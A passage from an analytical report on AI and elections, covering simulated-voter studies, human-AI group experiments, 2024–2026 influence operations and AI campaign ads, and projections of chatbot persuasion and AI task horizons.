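The teams' scores are a poor measure of influence. When a citizen changed an opinion, every team whose posts the citizen had recently seen received credit, whether or not those posts had contributed to the change. Teams also earned points for likes and re-shares, and seven students said they had switched to spam because the scoring rewarded volume. Only one of the four highest-scoring teams had worked for Hawthorne, the winner.

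The competition provides better evidence about the attackers. Three quarters of the students surveyed had never used a platform's official tools for controlling accounts with software, yet half of those surveyed afterwards said building a bot had been easy. But most of the students were technical, they started from a template, and no opposing team tried to catch their bots.

Vassar and colleagues also state that 59% of respondents could not distinguish other teams' bots from the AI citizens, but this figure includes the 32% who gave a neutral answer. Only 27% reported difficulty, and the survey measured respondents' confidence in telling them apart, not their ability to do so. More surprisingly, students felt less guilt and regret about spreading misinformation after the competition than before it. Organisers of similar exercises should discuss this with participants, especially since the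 students did not become more confident in spotting bots.

### Why a simulated voter is weak evidence about people

The audiences in all these simulations were AI agents, so the results apply to people only if the agents respond to arguments as people do. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) directly compares people with an AI agent. Chatbots tried to reverse the opinions of 8,913 people on subjects such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars, then tried the same with a simulated voter, always played by OpenAI's o4-mini. Any movement in the intended direction on a ten-point scale counted as a success.

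| Persuader | Success with people | Success with the simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |
| Average of all models tested | 51% | 76% |

The simulated voter was much easier to persuade than people were, and the researchers accept that it cannot stand in for them. They see some promise in the method because models that persuaded people well also tended to do well against the simulated voter. However, o4-mini persuaded people more often than GPT-4o did, but did far worse against the simulated voter. A company that used the simulated test to choose which models to restrict could restrict the wrong one.

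In a separate test, the simulated voter had to support or oppose ballot measures, and the persuaders succeeded in 57% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports rates of 65% to 94% for ten newer models. The researchers attribute these high rates partly to a "compliance-obedience bias", meaning that models trained to please users tend to give way when they play a voter. When the team trained two models to resist persuasion, the average change in their opinions fell by 62% and 49% against the same persuaders. The score therefore depends heavily on which model plays the voter.

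Unless a researcher supplies them, a simulated voter has none of the reasons a real voter may have to resist persuasion, such as belonging to a party, talking to friends who disagree, and having to live with the result. Running the same model a thousand times is also more like asking one person a thousand times than asking an electorate.

### Testing simulated people against real ones

Perhaps giving each agent the characteristics of a real person would correct for this. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 391 people in the UK. The participants gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each subject, and gave their opinions again. Six models then simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality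 and starting opinion.

Five of the six models showed no overall bias towards one side, but their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and gave too many neutral answers. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the participants' real starting opinions, all six failed, and adding demographic and personality details did not consistently help.

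This is a serious problem for simulations that run for many rounds, because each round introduces errors that the next builds on, even if the agents start with real opinions. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". The simulated Twitter ran for 50 rounds and Capture the Narrative for four weeks, so errors had plenty of time to accumulate in both.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides a second check, using real arguments from Reddit. It took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview, the forum used in the University of Zurich's covert experiment. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta for changing the poster's mind. Eight models, each playing the original poster, judged whether each reply would change the poster's view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

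Some models also accepted too many arguments that had failed with people, while others rejected too many that had succeeded, so researchers cannot correct for these mistakes by reducing every simulated effect by a fixed percentage. Combining several models may not help much either, because their responses matched one another considerably more than they matched the people's.

### Groups that include both people and AI

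Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put real people in a network with AI agents and had them all describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the researchers paired participants at random and showed them their partner's description without revealing who had written it. They varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the descriptions had become by the end.

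With 12.5% AI agents, the groups agreed somewhat more than all-human groups did, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. Agreement fell by 23% when a third of the group was AI and by 15% when half was. At 75% it recovered, but the groups settled on the agents' style of description. Groups led by people had used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those dominated by AI used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

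The agents had no instructions to win. They came from the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. A swarm might have the same advantage without explicit coordination. But many people have much stronger reasons to care about abortion or immigration than about how they describe a shape. The experiment was also small, with three AI agents in the 12.5% condition, so the exact percentages at which the pattern changes may not apply elsewhere.

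AI agents can also reduce division. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), the network that combined people and AI was the least polarised at the end. The researchers suggest that the agents may have bridged opposing views, and warn that the instructions given to them could shape opinion on a large scale. The operator of a swarm would choose instructions that suit the campaign.

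### Rehearsing the response

Tabletop exercises focus on the people who would have to respond. The University of British Columbia ran one at a conference in Vancouver in September 2025, about an election in the fictional country of Cascadia. *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the exercise. The 27 participants, academics and practitioners split between two sessions, played officials, technology companies, civil society groups, academics and people spreading disinformation. They first dealt with candidate deepfakes that few people had seen. Then, on the eve of voting, a streamer urged followers to use AI to make content claiming that the counting machines were faulty. This combination of people and AI resembles what Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect to see before autonomous swarms.

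The participants' average rating of the AI threat rose from 3.9 to 4.0 out of 5. Three people raising their ratings by one point would be enough to produce that change. The average rose from 4.5 to 4.6 in one session and stayed at 3.5 in the other. People who attend a conference on technology and democracy have probably already thought about the danger, so an hour or two of role play may not change their views much. The rating measures concern, so even a sharp rise would not show how dangerous the threat was.

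The discussions were more informative than the ratings. Participants considered the second scenario more serious because it came late and threatened trust in the count. Participants playing academics debated whether exposing harmful content would spread it further, and the groups recognised that ordering platforms to remove posts could create new problems. An election office can use these findings to decide in advance who will speak publicly and what evidence it needs before acting.

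A simulation cannot reveal such disagreements unless its designers build them in. But researchers can change one feature of a simulated attack and rerun it hundreds of times, which they cannot do in a tabletop exercise. A competition shows how motivated people use the tools, including in ways the organisers did not want, as when the students turned to spam. None of these methods measures whether a swarm would reach real voters or change their minds.

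A more direct test of false consensus would put volunteers into online discussions about a low-stakes local issue, after telling them that some accounts might be AI. Researchers could vary the number of AI accounts and the number of posts separately, then ask participants what they think and what they believe the rest of the group thinks. The second answer matters most for false consensus, and the simulations did not measure it. But a short discussion could not reproduce the trust an account might build in a community over months, so researchers also need evidence from real influence operations.

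## What AI did in elections from 2024 to 2026

Almost half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. One journalist warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned that AI would be used to manipulate public opinion.

The economist Guriev (2024) noted that the worst predictions had not come true by the end of 2024. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, similarly concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in the US election, and that people who spread false stories mostly kept to older methods such as staged or miscaptioned pictures. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that AI mattered little in 2024 for lasting reasons, so people should also be sceptical of claims that it will upend future elections.

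### Why more and better falsehoods may not change votes

The most common worry is that AI will flood elections with false information. Simon and Altay break this into three premises:

1. AI helps people produce false information more than it helps them produce reliable information.
2. The false information reaches people and gets their attention.
3. It persuades them.

They accept the first premise for the sake of argument. They consider the second the main bottleneck, because attention is limited and most people get their political news from a few sources they trust. They also think the worry focuses too much on supply. If people can already find as many false stories as they want, making more will not lead them to read more. Research suggests they can, since most people see little false content and a small group actively looks for it. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines already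 visits websites that agree, and would leave most of a thousand extra pages unread.

Campaigns have long found it difficult to persuade voters. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In one later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Party loyalty, social groups and personal experience influence a vote much more than any single message.

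A second worry is that AI makes falsehoods more convincing. Simon and Altay concede that cheap, realistic fakes help dishonest people more than newsrooms, which have a reputation to lose, but they think crude fakes are usually good enough. A slowed-down video or an old photograph with a new caption can spread widely because it supports what its audience already believes. A video's source also matters more than its quality. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC would have far more influence than a polished one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make the stranger trustworthy.

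Their answer to the third worry, personalised messages, is partly that campaigns still have to pay to show voters the messages, even if AI makes it cheap to write a different one for each voter. Campaigns that could already target people by several characteristics have mostly used just one, such as gender.

The argument about reach is the strongest, and it is consistent with the trials in which researchers struggled to get anyone to talk to a political chatbot. The argument about sources is weaker, because AI can help an unknown source imitate a trusted one and briefly benefit from its reputation, even if it can't earn the unknown source a reputation like the BBC's. The fake Irish bulletin imitated the national broadcaster, and the New Hampshire robocall imitated the president.

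### Reasons to worry anyway

A campaign can have a large effect in an unusual case even if the average effect across many campaigns is zero. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points to last-minute attempts to deter people from voting, and to invented events that are difficult to debunk. Attempts to deter voting don't have to overcome party loyalty, because a voter who is falsely told that the polling station has closed can stay home without changing any political opinion. If the false report spreads a day before the vote, there may not be time to correct it. Such cases are rare because a fake can change the result only if it reaches enough of the right voters in a close contest.

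AI can also harm elections without changing any votes. *Harmful Hallucinations* (McKay, Tenove and colleagues, 2024) describes AI's use in harassing candidates, which could discourage people from standing. Another possible harm is the "liar's dividend", the benefit a dishonest politician gets when the public knows that any recording could be fake. In 2024 a viral post claimed that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American research institute, explained that the plane was angled away and that thousands of people had been there. The post is an example of people dismissing real images as fake, but it was easy to refute and is weak evidence that such accusations work.

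Another objection is that researchers can count only the operations they find. Simon and Altay could reply that an operation must reach many voters to change many votes, which makes it hard to hide. Its content would be hard to hide, but millions of people could read a story without knowing that a foreign government wrote it.

Finally, 2024 may have been an early and mild test. Campaigns were reluctant to use AI then because they feared a bad reaction from voters and the press, according to a study that PolitiFact cites. They barely used it, so it could hardly have had a large effect, however powerful it was. Simon and Altay also relied partly on a 2024 review that found small persuasion effects, while newer, better chatbots have raised support for a policy by about 20 percentage points in survey experiments. This weakens their case against the third premise, but campaigns still struggle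 to reach people, which limits what they can do with a better chatbot.

### A robocall, an annulled election and a propaganda site

The best-known American case of 2024 had almost no chance of changing the result. Calls imitating President Biden's voice went out two days before the New Hampshire primary. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 of them. Biden won by more than 50,000 votes, even though he was not on the ballot and his supporters had to write in his name, so he would have won comfortably even if every call had lost him a vote. The calls could still have kept some people at home. Public records list who voted, so someone with the list of numbers called could test this by comparing turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who got no call.

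Romania's presidential election had a far more serious outcome, but AI's role is unclear. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been polling in single digits, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Intelligence files released by the president described undisclosed payments to influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending.

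The court's ruling mentioned undisclosed use of AI and undeclared funding. But the released files were mainly about coordinated accounts and hidden money, neither of which requires AI that can write or make videos. TikTok's recommendation system is also AI, and it helped the videos spread, but it belongs in a different threat model because the campaign did not build or control it.

It is also unclear how many votes the manipulation won, with or without AI. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties. Georgescu was barred from the repeat election in May 2025, but another far-right candidate won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. This suggests that much of Georgescu's support was genuine. Still, the annulment shows that manipulation can do great damage even if nobody proves that it changed the result, because a court may annul an election it no longer trusts.

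*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) provides better evidence about AI itself by comparing a Russian-linked website before and after it adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet and mostly copied articles from elsewhere until September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

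This supports Simon and Altay's first premise, that AI helps propagandists produce more, and suggests that the increase in volume did not make the output less persuasive. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget or their choice of targets, so AI may not account for all of the growth. The survey experiment also couldn't test whether the larger output brought more readers to the site.

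### Operations that OpenAI detected

AI companies can see some influence operations directly because the operators type their requests into the companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes one that used ChatGPT to write about the US presidential campaign, among other subjects. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the operators published articles on five websites and posted comments on X as more than a dozen invented people. OpenAI saw no sign of a meaningful audience and banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports a new set of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by the same group, that wrote comments about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics for social media accounts posing as local residents.

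These groups had less trouble writing posts than getting people to see them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others written by the same model at the same time drew almost none. Much of the difference therefore probably came from which accounts posted them, when they were posted, and what the platform promoted.

Views are a poor guide to influence. OpenAI tracked an operation called Stop News, whose YouTube channel used an AI newsreader and had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. The company found no evidence that people re-shared the videos or that news organisations cited them. OpenAI (2025) also corrected an earlier assessment of the operation. It had placed Stop News in the third category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, mainly because British websites appeared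 to be its partners. Outside researchers, including the French government's agency for detecting foreign interference, then showed that the operation had probably invented these partnerships, which made it look more successful than it was.

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 invented stories through seven fake reporters. Placing stories in existing publications is a better way to reach people than starting a new website, because those publications already have readers who trust them. But the number of stories doesn't show how many people read or believed them.

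Some such operations target policy debates rather than candidates. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that the company banned. Vote counts would not show the effect of an operation that influences a policy debate between elections.

OpenAI's reports cover only people who used its products and were caught. A group that runs a downloadable model on its own computers does not appear in them. The reports can therefore show what some operations did, but not how many there are.

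### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Open use by American campaigns grew far more quickly than anyone's count of covert operations. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. Its counts for 2026 rose throughout the year:

| Count published in 2026 | AI-made ads found | Spending | Share from Republicans or conservatives | Share with an AI disclaimer |
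|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September ones from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count found the advertisements in 34 states, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports it in detail. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a total of $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

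These counts are minimums, because the researchers could include only advertisements they recognised as using AI. They followed news reports, looked for visible signs of AI and searched for disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only advertisements that have them, so the true share with a disclaimer is probably lower than 27%.

The total is also less dramatic beside other political spending. All advertising in the campaign had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026):

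$187 million ÷ $7,000 million ≈ 2.7%

Not all of this money paid for deepfakes. The count includes uses as minor as generating a picture of a handshake instead of buying stock footage, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Most of the money was spent on showing the advertisements rather than making them. The 220 advertisements in the October count cost an average of about $620,000 each to show. Republicans told Axios that AI makes advertisements cheaper and easier to produce (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026), but this saves a campaign only a small part of the total cost unless a conventional advertisement costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to film.

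The most controversial examples came from the Texas Senate race, where the Democrat James Talarico was a frequent target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee made a video in which an AI-generated Talarico read out his old social media posts. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) points out that the posts were real but he had never read them on camera. An advertisement by his opponent, Ken Paxton, went further and showed an AI-generated Talarico delivering an invented monologue about God and gender while writing in a Bible with a crayon.

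A survey experiment could isolate what AI added in the first case. Some participants would watch the fake Talarico read the posts, others would hear an actor read them, and a third group would see neither. The difference between the first two groups would be the marginal effect of the deepfake. The second case needs a different comparison because both the speaker and the words are fake.

Comparing election results would be much less informative. Republicans made most of the AI advertisements, so comparing candidates who used AI with those who did not would largely mean comparing Republicans with Democrats. Spending was also uneven, and could explain a result in Texas or Georgia as easily as AI could. From 12 to 25 October, about two thirds of the advertising money in the Texas race supported Paxton, while 93% of the money in Georgia's Senate race favoured the Democrats.

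Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that, regardless of the election result, candidates may spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of explaining their policies, and voters may conclude that they can't believe anything. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. This disapproval did not deter campaigns, perhaps because people who object to a fake can still remember its message.

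### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns also used AI to hold conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that text voters, answer from campaign-approved material, and record what people care about. Some also try to change voters' minds. Together they can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one of these systems. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but thought it would help voters feel heard.

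Texting could change the earlier estimate of what it costs to persuade someone with a chatbot. Most of that cost was for ads to attract people to the conversation, which a campaign doesn't need if it already has voters' phone numbers. The cost then depends on how many people reply and keep replying. If a text costs two cents and one person in 100 has a real conversation, each conversation costs about $2, somewhat less than the $3.63 that researchers paid through Meta. If one in ten did, each conversation would cost 20 cents, and the chatbot would be a serious alternative to advertising.

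Campaigns could measure the effect fairly easily by texting a random half of their list and comparing how many people in each half voted. Such a trial would cover every step from receiving a text to voting, but because ballots are secret, it could measure only turnout, not whom people chose.

Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these systems may also give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. A human volunteer can do this too, but an AI could repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations before anyone notices.

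### How accurately chatbots explained voting

Voters also asked ordinary chatbots about the election. The Brennan Center tested how these chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, and Kevin Greene of Princeton University audited their answers to more common questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Some models refused to answer. Bode and Groome report that when models did answer, they were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and Spanish-speaking voters may have the fewest official sources in their own language.

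An error rate of 5% to 8% is low for one question, but a new voter might have five, about registration, identification, deadlines, the polling place and postal ballots. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one wrong answer is:

at 95% accuracy: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

at 92% accuracy: 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong closing time given to someone who votes in the morning. They also reached relatively few people. If each of the 8% of American adults who used chatbots for election information had asked one question about voting, four to six of every 1,000 American adults would have got a wrong answer. This estimate excludes AI search summaries.

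Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots' advice on which party to vote for. It gave them the views of invented voters and compared their advice with that of established online voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. They seldom recommended some other parties, even to voters who agreed with those parties' positions.

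Both favoured parties then lost seats, and the centrist D66, which the chatbots rarely put first, narrowly won the most votes. This rules out chatbots as the dominant influence on the election. They may still have had some influence, since the two parties might have lost even more seats without the chatbots' recommendations. Little more can be concluded from the available evidence.

### Why election results seldom reveal AI's effect

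As the Dutch case illustrates, researchers would need to see the same election without AI to know what AI did to it. The organisers of Capture the Narrative could rerun their invented election without the bots, but nobody can rerun a real one. Researchers usually compare places where people used AI with places where they did not. As the American figures show, this is unreliable because campaigns choose where to use AI for reasons that also affect the vote, such as party, money and how close the race is.

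Even a fair comparison could miss an effect large enough to matter. Suppose that campaigns had decided by coin toss which 200 of the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives would see AI advertisements. Suppose also that results typically differ from forecasts by five percentage points, because of scandals, local issues and errors in the polls. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups of districts would be:

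5 × √(1/200 + 1/235) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

An effect has to be about twice this size before researchers can confidently distinguish it from chance. They would probably miss an effect of half a point, which is enough to decide the closest races. A single election such as Romania's gives them only one result to study, so an effect would have to be very large to stand out.

Undetected cases distort estimates of how dangerous AI is. If skilled operators hide better than careless ones, the known cases understate the danger. They overstate it if journalists mostly report fakes that attract a large audience, because nobody counts the thousands that failed. Both probably happen, and there is no good way to tell which has the larger effect.

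The lack of a visible disaster is therefore evidence against very large effects, such as AI moving national results by ten points, but not much evidence against small ones. Researchers can measure small effects only by studying individual voters instead of election results, using turnout records, randomised messages or platform data on who saw what. AI companies, platforms and campaigns hold most of this information, and the people behind covert operations have no reason to share theirs.

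## Projecting measured effects to more capable AI

New AI models appear every few months, so most of the experiments described so far tested models that companies have already replaced. A legislature drafting a law has to consider the models people will use when it takes effect. To project present results to those models, researchers can extend a measured trend, ask which step between capability and outcome will improve, or write scenarios and collect forecasts.

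### Extending the trend in model size

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct trend. Their models differed enormously in training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. The largest used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase went with about 1.59 points more persuasion on the 0-to-100 agreement scale. The researchers put the effect of a leading model in 2025 at 10.6 points, so the projection for a later model is:

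persuasion effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute ÷ compute of a leading 2025 model)

This gives 12.2 points for ten times the compute and 13.8 for 100 times. Each additional point requires about 4.3 times as much compute, so reaching 20 points by increasing size alone would take roughly 800,000 times as much as a 2025 model used.

The slope also depends on which models the researchers include:

| Models | Added persuasion per tenfold increase in compute | Plausible range |
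|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models that the researchers post-trained identically | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The 2025 preprint and the version published in *Science* give the same three slopes.

The identically trained models are the fairest test of size, but the developers' own versions are closer to what people use. For those versions, the uncertainty range for the slope includes both zero and the average slope for all models, so it can't show whether size matters for commercial chatbots. Companies keep their training compute secret, so the researchers used outside estimates, and errors in those estimates tend to make the measured slope flatter. Differences in post-training can also hide an effect of size. Grok-3 was trained with an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o,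 but it moved people's views by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

Going by the trend across all models, matching that version's 3.5-point gain over the August 2024 version would take about 160 times the compute. A projection based only on size would therefore have missed one of the largest jumps in the data. Post-training is hard to project because there is no common unit for measuring it and companies publish few details about it.

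### Testing the trend on newer models

A trend is more trustworthy if it predicts later measurements. This one predicted the direction correctly. The chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested outperformed a campaign-style video and raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, up from about 13 in the 2025 study.

But the increase is too large for model size to explain. Going from 13 to 20.3 is a rise of 56%, while the compute trend gives about 15% for each tenfold increase. For size alone to explain the rise, compute would have to grow tenfold nearly four times between models released less than a year apart. This comparison is rough because the two teams measured opinions on different scales. The instructions, the amount of text and the companies also changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

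The 2026 paper contains another useful check, because Grok 4 took part in both of its experiments. These are the effects on opinions about the minimum wage, in percentage points:

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) |
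| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) |

Grok 4's effect fell by two points between the two experiments, although the model had the same name in both. This could be due to chance or to a change in design, since the chatbots in the second experiment always argued against the participant's view. The other companies' changes are about as small, so these figures can't show whether three months of progress made models more persuasive. Researchers could solve this problem by including the same older model in every new experiment, with the same instructions and a fixed word limit.

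### How long could an operation run without people?

A trend in persuasion describes only one link, acceptance. More capable AI might instead improve deployment by reducing the human labour an influence operation needs. The nearest measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

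Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued for two years, the longest horizon would be about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, it would be about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, roughly a ninth as long.

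According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long a person would need to do it. AI agents usually finish several times faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that AI can run an influence operation unattended for 27 hours. A job that splits easily into independent parts also doesn't count as long. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

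Most of the work in an influence operation consists of short tasks repeated many times, such as writing 10,000 posts, which models could do years ago. The ability to complete longer tasks would matter more for work in which each step depends on the last, such as building a convincing news site or rebuilding a network after a platform removes half of it.

Such work also requires judgement, which METR's main tasks mostly don't test. Those tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The November update added some tasks without clear answers. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which political argument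 will work on a town's voters is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

Results from real workplaces are also less impressive. Hong's article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in 2026. None met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares benchmark projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the projected length of task that models could complete with 80% reliability was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's models were this reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

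Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap between METR's own results and the companies' data. He extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability, and METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% reliability, so its figure for 80% must be lower. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone. Still, the gap is so large that these problems may not fully explain it.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and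 validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

How long an operation lasts unattended depends heavily on how often the AI makes a mistake that exposes it. Suppose the AI avoids such a mistake on 95% of days, and that each day is independent:

chance of lasting 60 days at 95% a day: 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

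chance of lasting 60 days at 99% a day: 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

A small gain in reliability could matter more than a large gain in time horizon. A person checking the accounts once a week might catch many of the mistakes, so operators have good reason to keep some human labour even when they could do without it. Neither reliability nor time horizon measures whether voters would see the posts or believe them.

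### Could personal agents increase reach?

Personal AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by, for example, sorting email, searching the web or making purchases, could improve the receipt link by getting political messages to more users. An ordinary chatbot mostly waits for the user to raise a political subject, which rarely happened in the eight-week covert experiment. An agent that prepares its user's news every morning can choose the subject itself. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that someone who gained control of agents people trust for political information could run large-scale persuasion campaigns.

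Agents could also reduce how many people a campaign reaches. If an agent screens its user's email, calls and texts, the campaign's messages have to get past it before they can persuade the user. This would hurt outside groups most and give more power to whoever controls the agent.

The number of people who use agents is therefore a poor measure of political reach. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate of 121 million daily chatbot users in March 2025, yet fewer than 1% of the people who saw their advertisement that year had a real conversation with their political chatbot. A projection needs the share of voters to whom an agent presents a political argument.

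### Scenarios and forecasts

Scenarios can cover changes that extrapolating a trend would miss, such as a company deciding to bias its agents. They are most useful when they include numbers that people can check later. *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very rapid AI progress, included projected time horizons. Naam compared these with the companies' internal data and found them more than 100 times too high at 80% reliability. By contrast, the scenario in which AI swarms lead the public to accept a postponed election has no date or probability, so no result could show that it was wrong.

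Few forecasts give a probability that AI will harm an election. Published forecasts are mostly about when AI will reach some level of ability. The survey in which 79% of AI researchers were concerned about manipulation is not a substitute for a probability forecast, because someone can be extremely concerned about an event they consider unlikely.

A forecast question is usable only if observers can tell whether the event has happened. One example is "Before the end of 2028, will a court annul a national election and name AI-generated content as a main reason?" The wording matters because forecasters could argue about whether AI was a main reason for Romania's annulment.

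Even a clear question may take a long time to test. If the chance of serious AI harm is 2% in each national election, the chance that 50 elections pass without any is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Fifty elections without the forecast event would therefore be weak evidence against a 2% forecast but strong evidence against a 10% forecast, under which the chance of such a run is only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

Forecasters can also estimate each step of a scenario separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a major company biases its agents, a 30% chance that nobody notices in time if it does, and a 20% chance that the election is then close enough for the bias to change the winner. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.6%. Estimating the steps separately shows which one the forecast depends on, but the result covers only one route to harm and so is only part of the total risk.

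### A worked example

The simplest projection for persuasion multiplies three terms. Suppose a conversation moves support by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until the vote, and 8% of voters have such a conversation. Average support among all voters then moves by:

10 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.32 points

The first two figures are close to Hackenburg and colleagues' results. The third is the share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. This third figure is a high estimate, because most of those people probably asked a factual question rather than arguing with a chatbot for nine minutes.

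Doubling any of the three terms doubles the result, but some could plausibly change more than others. The table varies one term at a time.

| Term | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a conversation | 6.1 points (a written message instead) | 0.20 | 15.9 points (the most persuasive chatbot) | 0.51 |
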